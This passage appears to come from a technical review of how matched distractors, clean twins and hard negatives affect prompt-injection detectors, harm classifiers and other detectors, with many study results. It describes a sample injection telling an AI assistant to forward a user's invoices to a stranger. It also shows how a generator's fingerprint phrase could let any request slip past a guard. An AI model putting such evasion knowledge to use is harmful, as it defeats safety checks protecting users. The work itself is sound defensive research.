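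Shire and Kim show that the result also depends on who wrote the benign prompts. They trained detectors of prompt injection and tested them on 1,472 benign prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. 600 were curated, meaning written for the test under fixed guidelines, and 872 came from three public collections of instructions and conversations. They then retrained two detectors with 419 additional hard negatives, curated benign prompts with security-related language. The table gives false-positive rates averaged over five training runs.

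| Detector | Curated prompts, before | Curated prompts, after | External prompts, before | External prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The hard negatives solved the problem on the curated prompts, but on the external prompts they made no difference for DeBERTa, and the modest improvement for DistilBERT was not statistically significant across the five runs. External results were much the same with fewer hard negatives, down to 100, so the number of curated examples was probably not the obstacle. The detectors seem to have learned what curated benign prompts look like. A stress test can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut, as a random split can, if its prompts resemble the ones added to training. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives drawn from public collections, which might have worked better.

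The ordinary test set showed almost none of this. DeBERTa's F1 score was 0.988 before the change and 0.989 after it, and even before the change the model flagged only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts. Mislabelled prompts cannot explain the false alarms, because a second annotator who had not seen the first labels agreed on whether a prompt was benign in 199 of 200 cases. A better threshold could not have removed them either. In one run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the stress-test prompts a score of 0.9 or more. No threshold that kept its F1 score at 0.95 or above brought the external false-positive rate below 10%, and the lowest average rate was 22.6%.

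Both the form and the source of a prompt contributed to the external false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts with an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest. The rate also varied by collection, from 37.0% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied no training data, to 4.7% for Dolly. Each factor remained significant after the researchers controlled for the other. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, had paraphrased every benign training prompt, so the detectors may have learned to treat its style as a sign of safety. That cannot fully explain the false alarms, because the rate for Dolly was low, although only 68 prompts came from that collection.

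Shire and Kim also changed the form of prompts directly. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of benign stress-test prompts placed inside the data format JSON, 79.6% of those surrounded with other text, and 91.8% of those preceded by an official-sounding instruction. It flagged 38.3% of the full stress set in its original form. If such edits don't change a prompt's meaning, they come closer to isolating a structural artefact than comparing different prompts does. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same as they built the set, but no independent annotators confirmed it.

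### Four tests of one classifier

The two-cue classifier from the worked example, for which we know the correct explanation, shows how much the results of these methods can differ. On a random split, it scores an AUROC of 0.99.

| Test | Result | What a worrying result establishes | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new source in which form is unrelated to harm | AUROC 0.70 | The learned rule works less well on that source, because of a shortcut or an unfamiliar kind of example | Shortcuts that all the sources share |
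| A baseline that sees only form | AUROC 0.95 | The dataset contains a shortcut, which the classifier may or may not use | Cues that the baseline does not receive |
| Harmful imperatives against benign imperatives | AUROC 0.90 | If the AUROC is near 0.5, the score shows no sign of using anything beyond the matched features, within the margin of error | Whether harm or an unmatched feature separates the two groups |
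| Benign imperatives alone | 100% flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Something that these prompts share with attacks is enough to trigger a flag | Missed attacks, and benign prompts of other kinds |

The last two rows are compatible because the content cue changes the scores of imperatives but never brings them below 0.5. A developer who ran only the matched comparison might conclude that the classifier judges content, and one who looked only at the false alarms might conclude that it ignores content.

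## What is a matched distractor, and what can matching achieve in principle?

A matched distractor is a benign training example that a developer builds to share the incidental features of a harmful example. If harmful prompts are usually imperatives, for example, the developer adds benign imperatives until a prompt's form no longer indicates its label.

Let Y be the label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), C the content that the classifier should judge, and S an incidental feature such as form, length or source. A training set is matched on S when

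P(S = s | Y = 1) = P(S = s | Y = 0) for every value s.

By Bayes' rule, P(Y = 1 | S = s) then equals P(Y = 1), the overall share of harmful examples, so S alone carries no information about the label. The condition concerns proportions within each class, so having equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a set of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts is matched on form if 95% of the prompts in each class are imperatives.

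*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) describes matching as reweighting. Each example with label y and feature s gets the weight P(y)P(s)/P(y, s). In the two-cue example, where only 5% of benign prompts were imperatives, each benign imperative would get a weight of ten and each harmful imperative a weight of about one half. Reweighting needs no new data, but it relies heavily on a few examples. If the data contain no benign imperatives, it fails, and somebody has to collect or write them.

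Even if S alone is uninformative, a classifier may still use it, because S may help in combination with something else. Schrouff and colleagues proved that the classifier with the lowest error on the matched data uses only C if two further conditions hold after matching: C contains everything in the input that helps to predict Y, and C is independent of S within each class. The error of that classifier then stays the same however strongly S and Y are associated in use.

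### Twins, look-alikes and other types

The types of matched distractor differ in what they share with a positive. Suppose the positive is an email with a bordered block of text containing an instruction for an AI assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger.

| Type | Benign example | What it shares with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | The same email without the block | Everything except the block |
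| Look-alike | The same email with a block saying that the office closes at five | Position, formatting and rough length |
| Vocabulary-matched | An email reporting that a colleague forwarded the invoices to a new address | The words of the attack |
| Source-matched | Another email by the same writer, working under the same instructions | Style and method of collection |
| Hard negative (not matched) | A newsletter article about attacks on AI assistants | The topic, and anything else only by chance |

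The terms "clean twin" and "look-alike" come from *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Kale and Vishwanath trained activation probes to detect prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. For each attack in one format, they added a clean twin, which is the same moment from a run of the same task without an attack, and a look-alike, which is the same formatted block with a harmless notice inside.

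A clean twin and its attack share the unchanged text, so every feature of that text is equally common under both labels, including features nobody has thought of and all combinations of features. The other types of distractor match only what the developer decided to copy. But twins leave one obvious cue, because the bordered block appears in every attack and in no twin.

Kale and Vishwanath tested the two types separately and together on six language models, in applications that the probes had seen in training. Each type mainly removed the shortcut it was built to remove. Adding twins alone cut the median share of twins wrongly flagged from 57% to 22%, but the share of look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding look-alikes alone cut the shares to 37% for twins and 12% for look-alikes. Adding both types cut them to 16% and 9%.

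Developers often find hard negatives by taking the benign examples that an existing model scores as most harmful, without checking individual features. A thousand such examples may all be about cybersecurity but consist almost entirely of questions, so the imperative form still predicts harm in the training data.

### How to build a matched set

A developer must first define the label precisely enough to settle the borderline cases that matching creates. Kale and Vishwanath count a text as an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. By that rule, a note asking staff to bring a laptop to a workshop is benign, even though it is an instruction in a document the agent reads.

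The next step is to list the incidental features and write the counterparts. For example, Wu and Wei (2026) built 522,671 pairs of requests for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. For most pairs, the language model Claude took a harmful request from a public collection, rewrote it as a real person might type it, and wrote a harmless twin that kept the form and as many of the words as possible. The median pair differs by seven words. For other datasets, they placed both members of a pair inside the same jailbreak template or injected document, so the surrounding text could not reveal the label.

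Someone then has to check that each distractor is benign. Replacing one noun in a harmful request can leave a request that is still harmful, and training on it as a negative teaches the classifier to let such requests through. The checker should see each text alone, without its twin or intended label. In Wu and Wei's data, such a check flagged 5.26% of pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and rarely because the twin seemed harmful. Wu and Wei kept all the flagged pairs and recorded the flags. That may be acceptable in a study of how probes improve with more data, but a developer training a guard model would do better to review or remove them.

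Writing twins can also create new cues. Wu and Wei ran a program that counted, for each word, the pairs in which it appeared only on the harmful side and those in which it appeared only on the harmless side. Once the difference reached 30, the program listed the word so that later pairs would use it on the other side. Even so, when writing ended, there were 13,896 more pairs with "never" only on the harmful side than with it only on the harmless side. For "own", there were 14,815 more with the word only on the harmless side. Editing about half of the one-sided pairs for the six worst groups of words reduced these differences to 7,377 and 5,988. Wu and Wei also rejected pairs whose harmful side contained words such as "hack" or "illegal". The count is still needed with such a ban, because a word that can appear only in harmless requests becomes a sign of safety.

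Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, provide a statistical test for such imbalances. With equal classes, if a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have one label, then

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

If 55% of a word's occurrences are in harmful prompts, its z is 1 when it occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, and 10 when it occurs 10,000 times, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a very large dataset almost every word will fail the test, so developers should also look at the size of the imbalance.

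Finally, the developer should put both members of a pair in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a classifier can do well or badly on a test prompt because it memorized the other member during training.

### The two-cue example after matching

In the worked example, 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones were imperatives, and a content cue pointed to the right label for 90% of each class. Suppose each class has 1,000 prompts, and the developer replaces 900 benign prompts of other forms with benign imperatives. Now 95% of each class are imperatives, so the weight on form is ln(0.95/0.95) = 0. The request for a birthday poem, an imperative with benign-looking content, now has log-odds of harm of −2.20, so its probability of harm falls from 68% to 10%.

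The classifier now uses only content and is 90% accurate under either distribution. Before matching, it was 95% accurate without a shift and 50% accurate after one. Matching therefore lowers accuracy by five percentage points if nothing shifts, but raises it by 40 if form stops predicting harm.

A developer who replaces fewer prompts gets only part of this benefit.

| Benign imperatives per 1,000 benign prompts | Probability of harm, benign-looking imperative | Probability of harm, harmful-looking polite question | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy after the shift |
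|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 32% | 95% | 50% |
| 200 | 35% | 36% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 500 | 17% | 47% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 750 | 12% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| 950 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Replacing 56 prompts stops the false alarms on birthday poems, but the classifier still misses harmful requests phrased as polite questions until the developer has replaced more than 500. Between those two points, it gives the same verdicts as the original classifier with its threshold raised to 0.9, and its recall after the shift is 45%. A developer who adds distractors only until users stop complaining about false alarms would therefore stop much too early.

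The amount of work also depends on how the developer matches the classes. A developer who keeps all the original benign prompts and adds only benign imperatives needs 18,000 of them to reach 95%. Adding 900 benign imperatives and 900 harmful prompts of other forms makes both classes half imperative, with a tenth as many additions. Kale and Vishwanath similarly added plain-text attacks, without the formatted block, as extra positives, although this changed little in their experiment.

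### When the distractors have a fingerprint

Now suppose one language model wrote all 900 replacement prompts and put the phrase "as a quick favour" in every one, and no other prompt contains it. Form is still matched, so a baseline that uses only form has an AUROC of 0.5. But the phrase appears only in benign prompts, so the classifier can recognise all 900 distractors from the phrase alone.

The remaining prompts, which lack the phrase, include 950 harmful imperatives and only 50 benign ones. Among these, the odds that an imperative is harmful are again 19 to 1, and the birthday poem is back at 68%. The original shortcut has returned, along with a new one that lets an attacker get any request through by adding "as a quick favour".

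On a random split, this classifier is 97% accurate, better than the 90% achievable from content alone. On prompts from real users, which don't contain the phrase and are imperatives half the time, it is 70% accurate and wrongly flags 55% of benign prompts. An internal score that rises after matching is therefore a warning sign. Adding benign imperatives from an unrelated source to the test set would expose the problem. The direct remedy is to have the same generator rewrite harmful examples too, so that its wording patterns appear under both labels.

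The same cause may explain a real case in search. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rank passages by relevance to a query, using irrelevant passages from the collection, irrelevant passages written by a language model, or both. Adding the model-written passages to the collected ones slightly improved ranking on one of four benchmarks and worsened it on three. Early in training, each model-written passage contributed about as much to the training loss as each collected one. By the end it contributed less than a hundredth as much, because the ranking model had learned to reject the model-written passages easily while the collected ones remained hard. But the model-written passages still had a strong effect on the ranking model's weights, slightly weaker than that of the collected ones at first and 1.4 times as strong by the end.

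The researchers conclude that the model was learning to recognise the generator's style instead of relevance. But many of the generated passages were vague or off topic, and the loss from them would also fall if they were easier, so the evidence that the model learned style is only suggestive. Collected hard negatives have a different problem, because as a search model improves, more of the supposedly irrelevant passages it ranks highest are relevant but unlabelled.

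### What matching on one feature leaves behind

Developers can match only the features they know about, except in twins, where the unchanged parts match automatically. Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to sort pictures of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. They added noise to the top of each picture, in a colour that usually agreed with the label, then matched the data on colour. In one version, the position of a small green cross also tracked the label, but they did not match on it. In another, the colour depended on both the label and the incidental factor, so no part of the picture showed the incidental factor alone.

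| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the cues are unrelated to the label | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Matched on colour | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Matched on colour, cross unmatched | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Matched, but colour mixes both factors | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

As in the two-cue example, the score in the second row is lower on familiar data and higher after the shift. In the third row, the network apparently relied on the cross instead. Look-alikes have this limitation too. Kale and Vishwanath built theirs in one attack format, and their probes wrongly flagged 11% of test look-alikes in that format but 49% of those in two other formats.

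Features that are matched one at a time can still predict the label in combination. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are long imperatives and half are short questions, while half of the benign prompts are short imperatives and half are long questions. Length and form are each evenly split within both classes, but together they determine the label. Clean twins prevent this because they have the same combination of features as the positives. A developer who matches features separately also has to check their combinations.

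### Should every word be uninformative?

Gardner and colleagues take matching to its limit. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that understanding language is such a task, and that every correlation between a single word and a label is therefore spurious. For example, "amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, so a competent reader considers how words combine.

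Their model of data collection explains why such correlations are so common. A writer draws examples from a pool in which a word is equally common under both labels, but rejects a share r of those that combine the word with label 0. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a share 1/(2 − r) have label 1, which is 67% if r is one half. Collecting more data from the same writers only makes the estimate of this share more precise.

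They also examined whether editing existing examples removes the bias. Under strong assumptions of independence, which they say human editors cannot meet in practice, a biased dataset yields unbiased edited examples only if the edits change the label half the time or alter every feature. In one set of edited questions, the median word had a label-change rate of 43%, and most correlations between words and the label disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label and the correlations remained.

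This result concerns the edited examples by themselves, not a classifier trained on both the originals and their clean twins. Clean twins always reverse the label, so if a word is associated with harmful prompts in the originals and every edit keeps it, the word is equally associated with benign prompts in the twins. The two associations cancel when a classifier trains on both sets. Words that the editor inserts, such as "own", do not cancel. To balance those, the editor also has to make similar changes that keep the label the same.

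Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that correlation is the wrong criterion, because it doesn't show whether changing a word would change the correct label. If restaurant reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" would not change the review's assessment of the food. If half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones use a negation ("the pizza wasn't disappointing"), neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task. His rule for choosing targets, which is a good one for choosing S, is to prefer features that predict the label but could be altered without changing it.

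Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing itself. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words is equally common under both labels, but a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" means, and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each one with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. They doubt that an intermediate level of balancing can remove all the shortcuts and keep the useful signal.

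Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that fully balanced data would be undesirable, because a model trained on it could not learn the default assumptions readers use to fill gaps in a text, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. Instead of more balancing, they recommend training on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models abstain when a text is ambiguous, and training on fewer examples. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social biases, where developers have a reason to stop a model from learning the default.

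Their impossibility argument applies to balancing everything, whereas a matched distractor differs from its positive in content by design and so leaves the intended signal in place. The argument about defaults is harder to dismiss. Gardner and colleagues themselves say that "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to classify film reviews accurately, and misleading only in a test of understanding. Developers of harm classifiers also want accurate verdicts, and words such as "bomb" are real evidence of harm. But attackers choose their words to avoid detection, so these correlations are less dependable than those in film reviews. Some systems already do something similar to abstaining, using a low-compute probe that passes uncertain cases to a slower classifier.

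### Matching too much

Matching on S discards real evidence if harm is one of the causes of S. Suppose S is a request for secrecy, and that in deployment 40% of harmful requests and 4% of benign ones ask how to do something without anyone noticing. Suppose also that, within each class, a content cue is right 90% of the time, independently of the secrecy cue. A classifier that uses both cues can be set to flag only requests where both point to harm, which catches 36% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of benign ones. If the developer matches on secrecy, the classifier has only the content cue. It then can't flag anything without wrongly flagging at least 10% of benign requests, which is far too many for a product with mostly innocent users.

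This is over-matching, and it can also happen with jailbreak templates. Wu and Wei put both harmful and harmless requests into these templates to test whether a probe can recognise harm in the wrapped request. A guard model trained only on such data would learn to ignore the template, even though people seldom use a jailbreak to ask for something harmless.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal account of what is lost. It calls a classifier f counterfactually invariant to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, where X(s) is the text as it would have been had S been s and all else stayed the same. An invariant classifier gives a request the same score whether its author phrases it as a command or a question. It also ignores any part of the text that S influences, even if that part helps to predict the label everywhere.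 For this reason, Veitch and colleagues proved, invariance is not always the best protection against the worst possible shift. It is the best protection under certain conditions, mainly that the association between S and Y is "purely spurious". This means that once S is known, the part of the text that S doesn't influence would be enough to predict the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues instead that associations in language are more often ones where changing the feature can change the correct label. Negation is one example, and secrecy is another if it is what makes a request harmful.

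We usually observe only one version of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be measured in ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, and harm datasets include both kinds. If a developer asks an expert to write a harmful request, the label comes first, and an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of S within each class. If an annotator judges a chat log, the text comes first, and the scores must be independent of S overall when an outside factor influences both S and the label. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier can meet them and still react to S. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives them for a wider range of causal structures and with fewer technical assumptions.

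Veitch and colleagues ran an experiment with product reviews in which the label caused the text. They gave common words an artificial ending that correlated with the label, then measured how many predictions changed with the ending. A training penalty based on the right condition reduced that share to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the wrong condition. On natural reviews, a classifier trained with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to the feature than one trained with no penalty.

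Schrouff and colleagues found that matching works best when the label causes the input, as with the digits. When the text causes the label, matching can make a classifier more stable but lower its accuracy more than necessary, because it creates a new association between content and S. Suppose annotators judge one dialect more harshly. To balance the labels across dialects, a developer has to give extra weight to the tweets in that dialect that the annotators accepted, which tend to be unusually mild. The dialect is then associated with milder content in the matched data. Adding a penalty that makes the scores independent of dialect would force the classifier to discard some information about content, so Schrouff and colleagues advise using the penalty without matching in such cases.

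## Did matching work in the fields that tried it first?

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers tried matched training data on toxic comments, film reviews, sentence pairs, AI-generated images and malware. The hip-fracture study matched only its test cohorts, but these researchers also retrained on the matched data, so their results are better evidence of whether matching can remove a shortcut.

### Toxic comments and identity terms

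Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a network on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096/0.005).

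For each of the most affected identity terms, the researchers added non-toxic texts until the proportion of texts with that term that were toxic matched the proportion in the whole dataset. This is the matching condition from the previous section, applied to one word at a time. They balanced each range of text lengths separately because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. By the same rough estimate, the dataset had about 270 non-toxic comments with "gay" and needed about 3,200 more. The team added 4,620 texts across all the terms.

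The added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be non-toxic. They checked 1,000 of the texts and found that 99.5% were. Articles were cheaper than new labelled comments, but they could have introduced a source artefact because every article passage had the same label. The team therefore trained a control network with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages.

To measure the bias, they put identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

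false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A value of zero means that the rate is the same for every term. The rate could still be high, because a classifier that flagged every sentence would also score zero. The false-negative version uses the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

| Measure | Original data | Random articles added | Matched articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
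| Differences in false-positive rates, summed | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| AUROC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false-negative rates, summed | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUROC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

With about 50 terms, the sum for one training run can't exceed about 50, so these totals apparently add up all ten runs of each network. If so, the average term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before matching and 10 to 11 afterwards. Adding random articles did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the added text, not from the extra data. Matching had almost no effect on the AUROC for ordinary comments, probably because few of them contain these terms.

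Template sentences are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which people had also labelled for the groups mentioned. It compared the first version of a public toxicity classifier with the sixth, whose developers had used Dixon and colleagues' method. One measure was the probability that a toxic text from the rest of the data scores higher than a non-toxic text about a given group. On template sentences, this probability rose from 0.43 in the first version to 0.91 in the sixth for "homosexual", and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

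On real comments, most of the improvement was in those shorter than 100 characters, where the original imbalance had been greatest and the developers had added the most text. Much less changed across comments of all lengths, though there had also been less bias to remove. The developers had added no non-toxic text about black or Asian people, and results for comments about them did not improve, even for short comments. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but the gains appeared mainly where the developers had added text, which is good evidence that the matching caused them.

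### Editing an example until its label changes

Dixon and colleagues had to know which words caused the problem, but a method used by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* does not require this. They paid crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and making only necessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Each edited review forms a matched pair with its original, and researchers call a dataset that includes such pairs counterfactually augmented data.

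A simple classifier trained on the original reviews had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so the associations cancelled out in the combined data. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with that of classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions.

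| Classifier | Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | Originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Linear (support vector machine) | Originals and edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT | Originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT | Originals and edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

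Adding the edits lowered scores on original reviews by less than two percentage points. The linear classifier gained 33 points on edited reviews, but that test set came from the same editing process as the training data. The gains of 2 to 6 points on the other three sites are better evidence that the classifiers had become less dependent on shortcuts. BERT relied less on the shortcuts to begin with, perhaps because of its pretraining, and gained less on the edited reviews.

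The edits left a recognisable style, and a BERT classifier could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. This did little harm because the workers had edited in both directions, so the style appeared under both labels. A developer who only turns harmful requests into benign ones would not have this protection.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried natural language inference, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who write such pairs often give away the answer in the hypothesis. A network given only the hypothesis was 60.2% accurate after training on 8,300 original pairs, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. When most of the training pairs were edited, its accuracy fell to 44.0%, so the edits made this shortcut much less useful.

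In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that classifiers trained with the edited pairs did no better on new data than classifiers trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and did worse on some deliberately difficult examples.

### Why narrow edits teach a narrow cue

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. If a premise describes two children eating pizza, an editor might turn a correct hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then appears under both labels, so the classifier learns to look only at the verb. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children". The number helps determine the correct label, but the edited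 pairs make it as uninformative as a shortcut.

Joshi and He formalised this with a linear classifier. If the edits change every genuine feature, training recovers the classifier that ignores shortcuts. If they change only features that carry a small part of the genuine signal, the classifier can be worse than one trained without edits.

The same thing could happen in a harm classifier. Suppose 90% of harmful requests name a dangerous substance and 90% ask how to avoid detection, while only 10% of ordinary benign requests do each. If the two signs are independent within each class, the presence of either one adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to the log-odds of harm, and its absence subtracts 2.20. A request that asks how to avoid detection but describes the substance without naming it then has log-odds of 2.20 − 2.20 = 0, a 50% probability of harm.

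Now suppose the developer replaces the benign examples with twins in which an editor has changed only the substance, and 10% of the twins still name a dangerous substance. The twins ask how to avoid detection as often as the harmful requests do, so the weight of asking this falls to ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, and the classifier gives the same request a 10% probability of being harmful. Narrow twins therefore cause over-matching on every sign of harm that the editor leaves unchanged.

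To test the explanation, Joshi and He sorted the edited inference pairs by type of edit. They then trained RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but pretrained on more text. Each training set combined 700 original pairs with 700 edits of a single type, and a comparison set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show percentage accuracy on four types of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed numbers | Negations |
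|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word swaps or insertions raised accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other three. Training on replaced phrases worked better on unfamiliar types, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. Results were also better on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where training on word swaps raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

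The variety of edits mattered more than their number. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. When they added more of the existing edits, the advantage over ordinary data disappeared at around 2,000 examples. Large sets of ordinary pairs contain many genuine signs of the label, whereas the crowdworkers kept making the same few kinds of change.

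The edits also strengthened a shortcut in the original data, where a hypothesis with a negation such as "not" was usually a contradiction. On pairs where the hypothesis contained a negation but was not a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

Edited pairs did not work better with a stronger network. On the second inference dataset, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference within the variation between training runs, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger network, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa could already learn from ordinary pairs most of what it would learn from the edited ones. Two networks from 2018 and 2019 are too few to establish a trend for current guard models.

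One response was to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely to change their sentiment. In some tests, training on these rewrites worked better than training on people's minimal edits. But freer rewriting keeps less of the original text, so it automatically matches fewer unknown shortcuts.

### AI-generated images and file formats

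Detectors of AI-generated images learned a shortcut from the way datasets stored their files. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection of real photographs and images from eight AI generators. The photographs were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and most had a quality setting of 96. The generated images were PNG files, which keep all the detail. The researchers found similar differences in five other datasets.

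Compressing a generated image made detectors much more likely to call it real. The detectors might have been treating compression as a sign of a real image, but compression can also destroy the traces a generator leaves. To separate these explanations, the researchers tested uncompressed real photographs, which contain no generator traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so compression itself must have pushed the detector towards calling them real.

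Image size was another shortcut. Each generator produced square images of a fixed size, while the photographs varied. The detectors resized everything to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much an image was resized. Several detectors did worst on real photographs about as large as the generated images they had trained on.

To match the compression, the team kept only photographs with a quality setting of 96 and compressed the generated images at the same setting. To match size, they used three generators that produce 512-by-512-pixel images and kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. They also balanced the subjects of the pictures. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

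Matching raised average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer design. The researchers compressed the PNG test images to quality 96 for the matched detectors but left them uncompressed for the unmatched ones. This favoured the unmatched detectors, which could still use their shortcut. When the researchers compressed the test images to quality 95, unmatched detectors averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing, and detectors matched only on compression averaged 67.2%.

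Matching did not raise accuracy for every generator. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points of accuracy after matching when tested on images from Wukong, another generator with the same output size. The unmatched detectors had apparently done well on Wukong partly by using image size as a cue.

Testing on unseen generators could reveal whether a detector relied on image size, because output sizes differed between generators, but not whether it relied on compression, because every generator's images in GenImage were uncompressed. Grommelt and colleagues expected removing the compression cue to lower scores on unseen generators, but it raised them slightly. They suggest that without the cue, the detectors had to learn generator traces that transfer better.

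A common alternative is to compress training images by random amounts. Grommelt and colleagues point out that this does not fully match the classes, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated images only once, and a second compression leaves its own traces.

Matching on compression and size also left other differences in place. Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection called LAION, while the real photographs came from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to tell the two collections apart by style. The researchers recommend taking real images from the generator's own training data. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) instead describes a detector built on a model of real images. It reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, which shows whether the detector's score depends on the difference in format.

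### Malware and packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it runs. Criminals use packers to hide malicious code, and software companies use them to protect their products. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined malware detectors that inspect a file without running it. In data from a security company, 75% of the malicious files and up to half of the benign ones were packed.

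When the researchers trained a detector on packed malware and unpacked benign files, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign files and 23.4% of packed ones. They then packed thousands of files themselves with nine widely used packers. A detector trained without any packed benign files flagged 99.8% of the benign files packed this way. That rate fell to 16.0% as they raised the packed share of the benign training files from none to all.

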